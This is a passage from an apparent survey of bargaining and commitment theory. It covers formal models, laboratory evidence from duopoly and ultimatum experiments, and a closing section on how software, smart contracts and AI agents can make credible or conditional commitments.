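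Bargainers could make moderate demands here if their commitments were more likely to hold. If backing down were impossible at least 37.5% of the time, a bargainer facing a demand for half would no longer gain by asking for 80%. Crawford shows more generally that compatible demands can be an equilibrium if commitments are likely enough to hold, but that if they are unlikely to hold, the only equilibrium has both sides making aggressive, incompatible demands.

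### A higher cost brings a larger share

In Muthoo's (1996) *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, both bargainers know from the start how much they would lose by backing down, and the loss grows with the size of the concession. If their demands clash, they settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of their gains from agreeing, after subtracting each bargainer's loss from backing down.

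Suppose backing down costs player 1 an amount *k*₁ for each unit conceded, and costs player 2 *k*₂. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which the demands add up to exactly 1 and player 1 gets

(1 + *k*₁)/(2 + *k*₁ + *k*₂).

If *k*₁ is 3 and *k*₂ is 1, player 1 gets two thirds. An equal division would not last. If both players had asked for half and player 1 raised its demand to 60%, the Nash bargaining solution would give it the full 60%, because player 2 loses much less by conceding. But if player 1 already has two thirds and raises its demand to 80%, it gets a share of about 72% and loses 25 percentage points for retreating from 80%, which leaves it with only 47%.

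In equilibrium nobody pays these costs, so the cost of backing down only affects how the players divide the unit. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a minority government in a strong democracy, which would suffer badly if it retreated from a public position. In a territorial dispute with an unelected government that could retreat at little cost, it can expect the better deal. He also warns that two governments with very high costs may reach a stalemate. This cannot happen in his formal model, where clashing demands always lead to a settlement. (An earlier paper, Muthoo (1992), in *Revocable Commitment and Sequential Bargaining*, uses revocable demands to connect Nash's one-shot demand game with bargaining by alternating offers.)

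Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, keeps the known costs but replaces the Nash bargaining solution with a final stage like Crawford's, in which each side either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. The demands still add up to 1, but many divisions are possible. With costs of 3 and 1, player 1's share can be anything from 60% to 80%.

A player who asks for too much makes the other side's refusal more credible. Suppose player 1 demands 85%, leaving 15%, and player 2 responds by demanding 35%. Together the demands exceed the whole by 20 percentage points. If player 2 conceded, it would get 15 points but lose 20 as a penalty for backing down. That is 5 points worse than deadlock, so it will stick to its demand. If player 1 conceded, it would get 65 points and lose 60, which is 5 points better than deadlock, so it gives way and player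 2 gets 35% instead of 15%. If player 1 had asked for 70%, player 2 could not have forced it to give way with any demand.

Higher costs narrow the range. If both costs are ten times as large, player 1's share must lie between about 73% and 76%. As the costs grow without limit, the share approaches 75%, which matches their 3:1 ratio.

Known penalties for backing down do not always prevent incompatible demands. In a 2005 model by Leventoğlu and Tarar, which Miettinen also describes, the bargainers make public demands and then exchange offers. Depending on how evenly matched they are, they may make incompatible demands, then agree at once but still incur penalties for backing down.

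### Attempts that may fail

A bargainer may also try to commit and fail, for example because the other side never hears of it. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen analysed such attempts in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). Making an attempt costs a little, and it succeeds with some probability. A bargainer whose attempt fails remains free to accept anything. If neither side is bound, they bargain as usual and, let us say, share equally. Three steps then lead both sides to demand everything:

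1. Committing to half or less achieves nothing that a flexible bargainer would not get anyway, and the attempt costs something.
2. Each side therefore expects the other to be flexible or to demand more than half. Any demand above half pays off only if the other is not bound, and in that case demanding everything pays best.
3. If the other side is trying for everything, a flexible bargainer gets nothing when that attempt succeeds. Trying too loses nothing in that case, and if the other's attempt fails, it may bring in the whole unit instead of half.

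The next table leaves out the small cost of the attempt.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of deadlock | Each side's average share | Gain from trying instead of staying flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 49.5% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 81% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| 99% | 98% | 1.0% | 0.5 points |

Unlike in Crawford's model, more reliable commitments make the outcome worse, until success is certain. If success were certain, a player would gain nothing by attempting commitment against an opponent who was also attempting it, so one side would save the cost and let the other take everything. If there is even a small chance of failure, an attempt is always worth making if its cost is low enough.

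It also depends on both sides acting without seeing what the other is doing. Duozhe Li showed in a 2011 comment that the problem disappears if one side can see the other's demand before deciding whether to commit. Suppose attempts succeed 90% of the time. The first bargainer can ask for about 94.4%. If the second then tries for everything, it gains 50 points in the 9% of cases where only its own attempt succeeds, and loses 5.6 points in the 81% of cases where both succeed. The expected gain and loss are equal, so even a tiny cost stops it from trying, and there is never a deadlock. The first bargainer averages 90% and the second 10%, so even the second does slightly better than the 9.5% it would average if both tried at once.

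The second bargainer doesn't need to know whether the first bargainer's attempt to commit succeeded, but has to see exactly how much the first demanded. Miettinen points out that Bagwell's argument about noisy signals applies here. If the second bargainer sees the demand with even a slight error, the first has no reason to moderate it, and the deadlock returns.

Letting bargainers try again also reduces the damage. In a later model (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen let commitments decay at random, and negotiations then resume. Bargainers now lose time instead of the whole unit, and they divide the unit more equally. In the equilibrium they study, the time to agreement depends on how fast commitments decay.

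The best-known alternative to this explanation of delay is Abreu and Gul's, in which a bargainer holds out to persuade the other that it may be an obstinate type who never concedes. Evidence on how disputes end is mixed. Miettinen cites Kiefer's finding that American strikes were about equally likely to end at any point, however long they had lasted. That fits commitments that decay at a steady rate better than it fits models of private information, which tend to predict that a dispute becomes more likely to end as it goes on. But Fenn and Rickman found that British health insurance claims did become more likely to end as they went on.

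A bargainer can also become committed without choosing to, simply by rejecting an offer. In Fershtman and Seidmann's (1993) model, negotiators who have turned down a deal cannot later accept a worse one, because the people they represent would hold it against them. When there is also a deadline, delay is unavoidable in this model.

Commitment can reverse the usual advantage in bargaining. When two players take turns making offers, the one who makes the first offer normally does better, since the other has to wait to reply. In a model by Miettinen and Perea (2015), both players can commit before each offer at a small cost, and each commitment lasts one round. The first proposer already has an advantage and prefers not to pay for a commitment. The responder commits to demanding everything except the minimum that the proposer would accept, and so gets the better deal.

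When many players bargain, the outcome depends on how many have to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, by Miettinen and Vanberg, lets players declare before each vote that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold, and the declarations bind with a given probability. If everyone must agree, there is always an inefficient equilibrium. There are also efficient ones, but only if declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. If a majority is enough, even a large one, every equilibrium is efficient, because a proposer who does not need everyone's vote can leave out whoever demands the most, so players avoid making the highest demand.

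### When today's deal sets tomorrow's starting point

Ellingsen and Miettinen's bargainers divide a single unit, while in Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), two players divide a new unit in every period. Each player either stays flexible or accepts a slightly lower payoff to commit to a demand of at least half, and commitments always succeed. If the demands clash, the players lose that period's unit. If both players are flexible, they repeat the last division they carried out. Each additional bit of the unit is worth less to a player than the one before, so an equal division gives them the greatest total payoff.

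Precedent seems to make conflict more likely, because winning everything once brings a lasting advantage. Pei finds that without this advantage, players commit only to demanding the whole unit. Either one side takes everything or both sometimes try to, and their payoffs never add up to more than 1. An equal split would give them about 1.41 in total if each valued a share at its square root.

With precedent, Pei constructs equilibria in which patient players with small commitment costs commit to exactly half in almost every period. Suppose commitment costs 0.01, the discount factor is 0.99, and the last division was equal. Each player then commits to half about 97.6% of the time, stays flexible about 2.4% of the time, and tries for everything about once in 7,000 periods. These probabilities make all three choices equally attractive:

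- Committing to half is worth about 0.71 in the current period, before the cost of committing.
- Trying for everything succeeds only if the other player is flexible. That happens just 2.4% of the time, but the immediate gain and the better precedent are together worth about 30, and 2.4% of 30 is again about 0.71.
- Staying flexible saves the cost of 0.01. But if the other player happens to try for everything, the flexible player gets nothing now and can expect nothing from then on.

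The small chance of a grab cannot disappear. If both players were certain to commit to half, either could save the cost of committing by staying flexible, and the other would then want to take everything. Conflict therefore persists in this equilibrium, but only as a rare event that gives both players a reason to commit.

The players also never rely on a punishment that both would want to cancel. If one player takes everything, that player keeps getting almost everything, which hurts the other player but wastes very little. Pei shows that such equilibria exist, but not that players will find them. The same game has other equilibria with much more conflict, including some in which both players keep fighting over the whole unit once either has won it.

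### Changing plans before a deadline

In the bargaining models, the modeller decides when each side can commit. In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (2008), Guillermo Caruana and Liran Einav tried to derive that timing from the players' own choices. Each player chooses an action and may change it as often as they like before a deadline, but every change has a cost. Only the actions in place at the deadline determine the payoffs. The cost of a change starts at zero and rises until no change could be worth making, so players become committed gradually. For two players with two actions each, Caruana and Einav found a unique subgame perfect equilibrium that does not depend on the order of moves.

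In the entry game, suppose the entrant has prepared to enter and the incumbent has prepared to fight. The incumbent would gain 2 by switching to yielding, and the entrant would save 1 by withdrawing. If both face the same rising cost of switching, the entrant is locked in first, when the cost passes 1. The incumbent still gains by yielding at that point, so it will yield. The entrant foresees this and enters, and the incumbent gets 2.

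Now suppose the incumbent's cost rises three times as fast as the entrant's. A change that costs the entrant 0.7 then costs the incumbent 2.1, more than the 2 it would gain. The incumbent is now committed to fighting, while the entrant would still accept a cost of 0.7 to avoid losing 1. An entrant that foresees this never prepares to enter. The incumbent prepares to fight from the start, changes nothing and gets the full 5. For this to work with these payoffs, the incumbent's cost must rise more than twice as fast as the entrant's. A player that can lock itself in has to do so while the other side can still respond.

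Yuichiro Kamada and Michihiro Kandori's *Revision Games* (2020) models players who prepare actions that everyone can see and can revise them for free, but only at random moments. The players then play the game once, using their latest prepared actions. Kamada and Kandori showed that players can sustain cooperation this way even though they never meet again.

Take the quantity duopoly, in which each firm earns 1,800 if both produce 30, and 1,600 at the Cournot quantity of 40. Suppose chances to revise arrive once a minute on average and both firms can revise when one comes. They plan to prepare 30 at first and to move towards 40 as the deadline approaches. If either firm departs from the plan, both switch to 40 at the next chance. The best plan that the firms can sustain in this way is:

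| Minutes left when a chance arrives | Quantity each prepares | Each firm's extra profit over Cournot | Gain from cheating if no more chances come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 or more | 30 | 200 | 225 |
| 1 | 30.9 | 198 | 188 |
| 0.5 | 35.5 | 140 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 39.1 | 34 | 2 |
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

A firm that cheats gains only if no further chance arrives before the deadline. That becomes more likely as time runs out, so the plan moves towards 40 to reduce the gain from cheating. Close to 40, this gain falls much faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the firms can sustain a little cooperation almost until the end. If they start early enough, each earns about 1,743 on average, which captures roughly 70% of what full collusion would add.

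The firms can sustain cooperation only if they can reduce it a little at each revision. In a prisoner's dilemma with only two actions, they cannot do this, and the gain from defecting does not shrink. A player who can revise with little time left will therefore defect. Players then have no later cooperation to lose by defecting slightly earlier, and the same reasoning extends back to the start.

Revision chances can also determine which equilibrium players reach. In *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (2014), Calcagno, Kamada, Lovo and Sugaya studied games in which each player's chances to revise arrive separately. If one outcome is best for both players and there is enough time, it is the only equilibrium outcome. The player who gets the first chance can prepare their part of that outcome immediately, because the other will almost certainly get a chance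 to follow. If both had to revise at the same moment, each might stay with a worse equilibrium because they expected the other to stay.

When the players prefer different equilibria, the result is again almost always unique, and having fewer chances to revise can be an advantage. In the battle of the sexes, suppose Ann has prepared for the concert, which she prefers, and Bob for the match. Just before the deadline, either would give in if given the chance, since another might not come. With more time left, each would rather wait for the other to give in. If Bob gets chances to revise twice as often as Ann, he is more likely to be the one who can still prevent a mismatch, so she can hold out until closer to the deadline. Bob foresees this and gives in, so they go to the concert, even though Ann's only commitment is that she can change her plans less often.

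### Experiments with gradual and partial commitment

Ala Avoyan and João Ramos tested a mechanism of this kind in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (2023). They used the minimum-effort game, in which each person's effort reduces their own earnings, but everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Everyone does best when all make a high effort, yet groups in the laboratory tend to slide towards low effort because nobody wants to make an effort that one other person can waste. Before playing, participants announced what they would do and had random chances to revise the announcement, which became binding at the deadline. In theory, this should lead them to the efficient outcome. The mechanism raised payoffs and produced more efficient results than several forms of nonbinding communication. The experiment supports the prediction when players have common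 interests, but it does not test whether revision can sustain cooperation when each player is tempted to cheat.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, describe a 2024 bargaining experiment in which Chen and colleagues looked more directly at how firmly people choose to bind themselves. The person responding to an offer first chose a minimum acceptable offer and a cost of accepting less. A minimum of 5 with a cost of 3 is only a partial commitment, because accepting an offer of 4 would still leave a gain of 1. Proposers conceded more when the cost was high enough to make the minimum credible, but responders often chose partial commitments anyway. Knowing about the proposer's own commitment did not change responders' choices, so they do not seem to have chosen partial commitments out of fear of deadlock.

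Chlaß and Miettinen's own experiment used commitments that could not be revoked. A proposer and a responder divided 12 euros, and without an agreement the proposer got 2 and the responder nothing. When only responders could commit, they could have demanded 10, but they mostly settled for about half. When both could commit, proposers had nothing to gain from committing, yet they also tended to commit to an equal split. In the late rounds almost every pair agreed in both versions, while participants who could not commit in advance still rejected many offers. Ellingsen and Miettinen had predicted deadlock when commitments are uncertain, but this experiment did not test that prediction because its commitments never failed. Miettinen's survey mentions one dissertation, by Giwa (2010), whose results supported the prediction.

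## How people behave in the laboratory

The theory of leadership predicts that leaders will take as much as their position allows and that followers will give way because that earns them the most. Huck, Müller and Normann (2001) tested both predictions in *Stackelberg Beats Cournot*, with students playing firms in a quantity duopoly.

### Leaders who gained nothing by leading

The market was the earlier duopoly with every quantity divided by five. Each unit earned a firm 24 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ after costs, so a leader should produce 12 and its follower 6, while firms that choose at the same time should produce 8 each. The students played ten rounds with pen and paper, choosing whole quantities from 3 to 15 and reading their profits from a table. Some kept the same partner throughout, and others had a random partner each round.

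A companion paper, *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999), gives the average and spread of the quantities chosen under random matching. From these we can work out average profits if we assume that simultaneous choices were uncorrelated.

| | Theory | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's quantity | 12 | 10.2 |
| Follower's quantity | 6 | 8.3 |
| Leader's profit | 72 | about 51 |
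| Follower's profit | 36 | about 42 |
| Each firm's quantity if they choose at once | 8 | 8.1 |
| Each firm's profit if they choose at once | 64 | about 61 |

Markets with a leader produced 18.5 units in total, close to the predicted 18 and well above the 16.1 of markets without one. Stackelberg "beats" Cournot in the sense that buyers get more and the market is more efficient. But leaders earned about 10 less than firms that chose at the same time, so the value of commitment was negative. In fixed pairs, firms that chose at the same time partly colluded, and leaders and followers also competed less intensely, though they still produced more than firms without a leader.

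Followers gave almost exactly their best reply when the leader produced 7 or less. When the leader produced more than that, followers exceeded their best reply by more than one unit on average. The extra output reduced the leader's profit much more than the follower's. For example, if the leader produces 12, a follower that produces 7 instead of its best reply of 6 lowers its own profit from 36 to 35 and the leader's from 72 to 60.

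### Choosing when to move

In *To commit or not to commit*, each student played a firm and chose whether to commit to a quantity early or wait to see what the other firm had done, as in Hamilton and Slutsky's second model. Thirty students in three groups of ten played 30 rounds with random partners. They committed early 61% of the time, but chose the leader's quantity of 12 in only about a tenth of those cases. Only 24 of 445 markets ended with one firm producing a leader's quantity and the other giving its best reply.

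| Early choice | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 55.0 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 53.5 |

In theory, committing to produce 8 never does better than waiting. In the experiment, it earned about 6 more than waiting, because students who waited often sacrificed profit to punish a greedy leader. One student produced 12 in many of the early rounds, then gave up and produced 8 in each of the last ten.

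Followers moved further from their best reply as they gained experience. The next table uses straight lines that Huck and colleagues fitted to followers' quantities in each half of the experiment.

| Leader's quantity | Follower's best reply | Typical reply, rounds 1–15 | Typical reply, rounds 16–30 | Leader's profit after the later reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 65 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 63 |
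| 10 | 7 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 50 |
| 12 | 6 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 25 |

By the second half, followers were producing less when the leader produced little and more when the leader produced a lot. Leaders noticed, and the share of early commitments to 6 or 7 rose from 10% to 24%. In two of the three groups, followers began by producing about 8 whatever the leader did, which makes 8 the leader's best choice too, and later rewarded restraint. Followers in the third group began close to the best reply and by the end had only reached the stage of producing about 8 regardless of the leader's choice.

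The firms may have failed to establish a leader because they were identical, so nothing indicated which should lead. Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005), in *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, therefore gave one firm a unit cost of 6 and the other 8. Van Damme and Hurkens's argument from risk predicts that the low-cost firm will commit to 13 and the other will wait and produce 5. In 300 markets, the low-cost firm led 94 times and the high-cost firm 53 times. Both committed early in 107 markets and both waited in 46. Low-cost firms that committed early produced 8.99 on average, almost exactly the Cournot equilibrium quantity of 9, and chose 13 in only 16 of 201 cases.

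Followers in this experiment stayed closer to their best reply. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that unequal costs made them less averse to unequal profits. But the few followers who faced a quantity of 12 or 13 still produced at least two units too many on average, so there is little evidence that they tolerated greedy leaders. Students also had little reason to learn to wait, because when both had committed early, waiting and giving the best reply would have raised profits by only 12.5%, or about 35 pence in final payments.

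Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, tested Hamilton and Slutsky's other model, in which firms first announce when they will produce. Both firms should choose to move early, but a substantial proportion of students chose to move late. In the published version (2006), Fonseca, Müller and Normann explain that, given how students behaved once the order was set, the students faced something like a coordination game with two symmetric equilibria. The profits from *Stackelberg Beats Cournot* show how this can happen, because each firm earns more by choosing the same time as the other. If the other firm moves early, moving early earns about 61 and moving late about 42. If the other moves late, moving early earns about 51 and moving late about 61.

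Leadership models predict behaviour better when firms compete on price than when they compete on quantity. Hildenbrand (2010) surveyed duopoly experiments in *Cournot or Stackelberg competition?* and found that Stackelberg outcomes were rare in quantity competition but a more appropriate prediction in price competition. He also found methodological problems in the experiments. Fonseca (2019) studied price-setting firms with unequal costs that chose when to set their prices. As predicted, low-cost firms moved first more often than high-cost firms, and between 40% and 57% of observations fitted equilibrium play, depending on the treatment. Followers have little reason to resent the predicted leader-follower outcome in that game, because it is better for both firms than simultaneous choice and minimises the difference between their profits.

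### Refusing money

The ultimatum game isolates the follower's decision. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive amount, so a threat to refuse a small offer is as empty as the incumbent's threat to fight.

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first experiment with the ultimatum game, using sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture notes, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37% on average, and 7 of the 21 offered an equal split. When participants played again after a week to think it over, the average offer fell to 32% and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

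*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4% of the money, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Average offers ranged from 26% among participants in the Peruvian Amazon to 51% in a Japanese experiment, and refusal rates varied even more. Another meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less. The threat to refuse therefore earns responders a large share, but at these rates about a sixth of the money is lost.

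Larger sums change responders' behaviour more than proposers'. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, moving from the smallest sum to the largest, relative to income per head, lowered the share offered by less than 6 percentage points and also made refusals less common. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, used higher stakes than earlier studies and found that refusal rates approached zero. Responders who would give up a few dollars to punish a low offer may be unwilling to lose several months' income.

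Some experiments ask responders to state the lowest offer they will accept before they know what the proposer has offered. The answer binds them, but the proposer does not see it, so it cannot influence the offer the way an observed commitment could. Even so, Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered more under this method and responders were less willing to accept a given offer. One suggested reason is that the method makes people think more about fairness.

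In theory, responders have much more power if they can commit themselves and the proposer can see it, but those in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment mostly asked for only about half. Like the leaders in the duopolies, they did not take everything a purely selfish opponent would have conceded.

### Dislike of unequal shares

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple explanation in 1999. People care about their own money but dislike having less than someone else, and to a lesser degree dislike having more. If a player gets *x* and the other gets *y*, the player's payoff is

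*x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0),

where α measures dislike of being behind and β dislike of being ahead. In 289 estimates from 40 articles, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β.

Accepting a share *s* of the money is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) to a responder, so refusing is better if *s* is below α/(1 + 2α). With the average α, the lowest acceptable share is 24%, which fits the fact that most responders refuse 20%. A proposer gives up money to make the shares more equal only if β is above one half. With the average β, a proposer who knew the lowest share the responder would accept would offer exactly that, so most of the generosity in the ultimatum game probably comes from fear of refusal.

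The same estimates can be tried on a simplified duopoly in *To commit or not to commit*. Forty other students played ten rounds in which they could produce only 6, 8 or 12. They committed early in 34% of cases. Waiting earned 62.6 on average, compared with 61.3 for committing to 8 and 51.8 for committing to 12. Followers replied as follows:

| Leader's quantity | Followers producing 6 | Producing 8 | Producing 12 | Best reply for money alone | Best reply with average α and β |
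|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 19 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 41 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The model predicts the most common reply in every row. When the leader produces 12, a follower earns 36 to the leader's 72 by producing 6, and 32 to the leader's 48 by producing 8. A follower with an α above 0.2 prefers the smaller profit with the smaller gap. When the leader produces only 6, a follower earns 8 less by producing 6 instead of 8. Only a follower with a β above 0.4 would prefer that, and unsurprisingly only two students did it. The three who answered 12 with 12 left both firms with no profit, which a follower would prefer only with an α above 2.

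### Error, learning and reciprocity

Random mistakes probably don't fully explain why followers produce too much, even though small losses give people little reason to correct a mistake. The simplified duopoly offers a fairly clean test. Producing 6 in response to 8 lowers a follower's payoff by 4, and so does producing 8 in response to 12. If followers were making random mistakes, the two choices should be about equally common, but 3 of 45 followers made the first and 14 of 27 made the second. The students also evidently understood the payoff table, since they gave the best reply to 8 more than 90% of the time.

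Experience also counts against confusion. Half of the followers who faced a quantity of 12 in the first five rounds of the simplified game gave their best reply, but only 4 of 15 did so in the last five. Groups provide another check, since people who decide together can correct one another's reasoning. Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist?*, compared groups and individuals in a Stackelberg market. They found no difference when the market operated once, and when it was repeated, groups were further from the subgame perfect outcome. (In a repeated market a group might punish in order to influence later rounds, so the comparison for a single round is more informative.)

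A fixed dislike of inequality does not explain everything either. In the 30-round experiment, a follower with the average α would answer a quantity of 12 with about 7.9. This matches the typical reply of 7.8 in the first half, but the reply of 9.9 in the second half would require an α of nearly 2. Reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness and harm with harm, may explain the change. As more leaders showed restraint, followers may have come to see a quantity of 12 as a more deliberate insult. Three students in this experiment almost always waited, and when they became followers they mostly copied the leader's quantity, one of them in all but one round.

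Followers may also have punished leaders to teach them restraint. A follower gains from punishing a leader only if the two meet again, and in groups of ten, each student met every other about three times in 30 rounds. The personal benefit was still small because students did not know when they were meeting the same person, but followers as a whole gained when leaders learned restraint. The experiment cannot fully separate this motive from anger.

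The results of high-stakes ultimatum games are a problem for Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Doubling the money doubles every term in the formula, so the lowest share a responder will accept should not depend on the stakes. If refusals almost disappear when the sums are large enough, people seem to have a limit on how much money they will give up to punish someone.

### Does costly punishment refute subgame perfection?

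A defender of Selten's test can answer that the experimenters' payoffs measure only money and leave out whatever else the players care about. Suppose a responder with the average α of 0.467 is offered 10%. Accepting is worth 0.1 − 0.467 × 0.8, or about −0.27, and refusing is worth 0. The responder prefers to refuse, so the threat is credible. On this view, the experiments refute the assumption that people care only about their own money, and a proposer who offers 40% to an unknown responder may be reasoning backwards correctly.

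This reply would explain nothing if theorists could invent a new taste for every surprising choice. It does explain behaviour when preferences estimated in one setting predict choices in another, as the average α and β do in the simplified duopoly. This success is modest because the estimates are averages across many people and players in the duopoly had only three quantities to choose from. A stricter test would measure each person's α and β in one game and use them to predict that person's choices in another.

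If the preferences are real, they also change what a leader should commit to. In the full duopoly, a leader who cares only about profit and knows that its follower has the average α and β should produce just under 7. The follower then produces the same amount and the leader earns about 70, almost as much as the 72 it would earn by producing 12 against a purely selfish follower. Leaders who actually committed to 7 earned only 58.5. They did not know what kind of follower they would meet, or whether the other firm was also committing early.

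## Commitment by software and AI agents

Unlike a student who planned to punish a greedy leader, a program may be able to prove in advance that it will carry out its threat, because other players can sometimes read its instructions. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game lets a program set its prices, and the program starts a price war after any entry. If the entrant can inspect the program and is sure that nobody will change it, the entrant stays out. The incumbent then gets 5 without buying equipment or building a record of costly fights.

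### What binds a program, and what frees its owner

Readable code shows what a program would do, but the program commits the incumbent only if the incumbent cannot replace it. After entry, switching to a program that yields would raise the incumbent's payoff from 0 to 2, so the incumbent will switch if doing so costs less than 2. A replacement cost above 2 deters switching, much as the fine deters yielding. A delay can also deter it, for example if the price war would be over before the new software was ready.

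The entrant must also know that the code it has read is the code that runs. Some chips can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software loaded on them. An entrant that trusts the chip's manufacturer can compare this statement with the published code, but it still cannot tell whether a manager reviews each price before it takes effect. Small doubts can together defeat the commitment. Suppose the entrant is 80% sure that the incumbent runs the published program and, if so, 80% sure that the incumbent would leave it in place. It then expects a fight with probability 64%, just below the two thirds needed to keep it out.

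A smart contract makes replacement harder. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many independent computers, which run the program automatically. The incumbent could deposit 3 in a contract that destroys the money if the incumbent yields, which would make yielding worth −1. Unlike the bet in Schelling's house sale, this contract involves no third party who could be paid for a release, because nobody receives the deposit. But the contract can act only on what the blockchain records. It needs a data feed to report whether the incumbent has cut its prices, and the incumbent might bribe whoever runs the feed. Many smart contracts also have a key that lets their developers change the code, so replacement is still possible.

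A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. Freezing the weights prevents further training, but the operator can still change the model's instructions, filter its answers or switch to another model. The weights are also much harder to interpret than a line of code. An entrant could test the model on simulated entries but could not be sure the model would respond the same way to a real one.

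Theoretical work usually assumes these problems away. In the model of Sauerberg and Oesterheld, for example, all the followers observe the leader's commitment perfectly.

### Programs that read each other

Committing unconditionally to cooperate does not help a player in the prisoner's dilemma, because the other player then defects and gets 5, leaving the first with 0. Each player needs to commit to cooperating only if the other makes the same commitment. Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs could do this in *Program equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that can read the text of the other's before choosing an action. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

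1. If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.
2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects. The player who deviated gets at most 1.

Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. The threat to defect is credible because neither player has any choices left after submitting their program.

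Comparing texts is fragile, though. If one programmer adds a blank line, the two programs defect against each other even though they would otherwise behave identically. *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), by Caspar Oesterheld, proposes a program that simulates its opponent instead. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without simulating. Otherwise it works out what the opponent would do against it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until a simulated program cooperates without simulating further, which takes 20 steps on average. Every earlier step copies that action, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average against this opponent.

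Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet generalised the idea in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010). They defined conditional commitments without circularity, so any pair of commitments determines what both players do. Players may also decline to commit. They proved that in any two-player game, equilibria with such commitments can produce every combination of payoffs that the players could achieve together, as long as each gets at least their minmax payoff. The ordinary folk theorem establishes a similar range only for infinitely repeated games with patient players.

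The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes the players will reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could cooperate half the time, and one could defect while the other cooperates the rest of the time. Their average payoffs would be 4 and 1.5, which the theorem allows just as it allows 3 each. So the players still have something to bargain over, and each would like to set the terms.

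### Private information

Conditional commitments can also help players who know things that others do not. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. Country A is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and only A knows which. War is worth 70 to a strong A and 30 to a weak one. If B offers 70, A always accepts and B keeps 30. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B expects only 10, for an average of 40. B therefore makes the low offer, and they go to war half the time.

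If A is strong, it could prove this by showing B its military plans, but B might use them to prepare. If B's preparations cut A's chance of winning to 55%, B would need to offer only 45. A would rather keep its plans secret and fight, which is worth 70 to it.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, 2023) addresses this problem by letting a player commit to reveal private information on condition that the other player has made a suitable commitment about how to respond. A could reveal its plans on condition that B's program will offer 70 to a strong A and not use the plans for anything else. There would then be no war, and B would expect 50 instead of 40. The paper proves a folk theorem that gives sufficient conditions for avoiding such waste.

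In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) object that conditional commitments of this kind require players to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical. For example, a company may not want a competitor to read its negotiating software, even if both would benefit from the resulting agreement.

### Racing to commit first

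When players want different outcomes, each may try to commit before the other. Daniel Kokotajlo called this *The Commitment Races problem* in a 2019 essay. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or go straight. A promise to pay money gives one of them an advantage.

| | Driver 2: swerve | Driver 2: straight |
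|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Driver 1: straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The drivers' total payoff is highest, at 3, when driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. But driver 1 can make a binding promise to pay 20 to driver 2 if that happens. Swerving while driver 2 goes straight would then leave driver 1 with −19, which is worse than a crash. Driver 1 now prefers to go straight whatever driver 2 does, so driver 2 swerves. Driver 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay, but the total falls to 2.

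Driver 2 could prevent this by making a similar promise first. If each driver promises before learning of the other's promise, each would rather crash than pay, and both lose 10. The two commitments are incompatible, like Schelling's crossed letters. If driver 1 expects to get 1 when neither commits, promising is worthwhile only if the chance that driver 2 is doing the same is below one in twelve.

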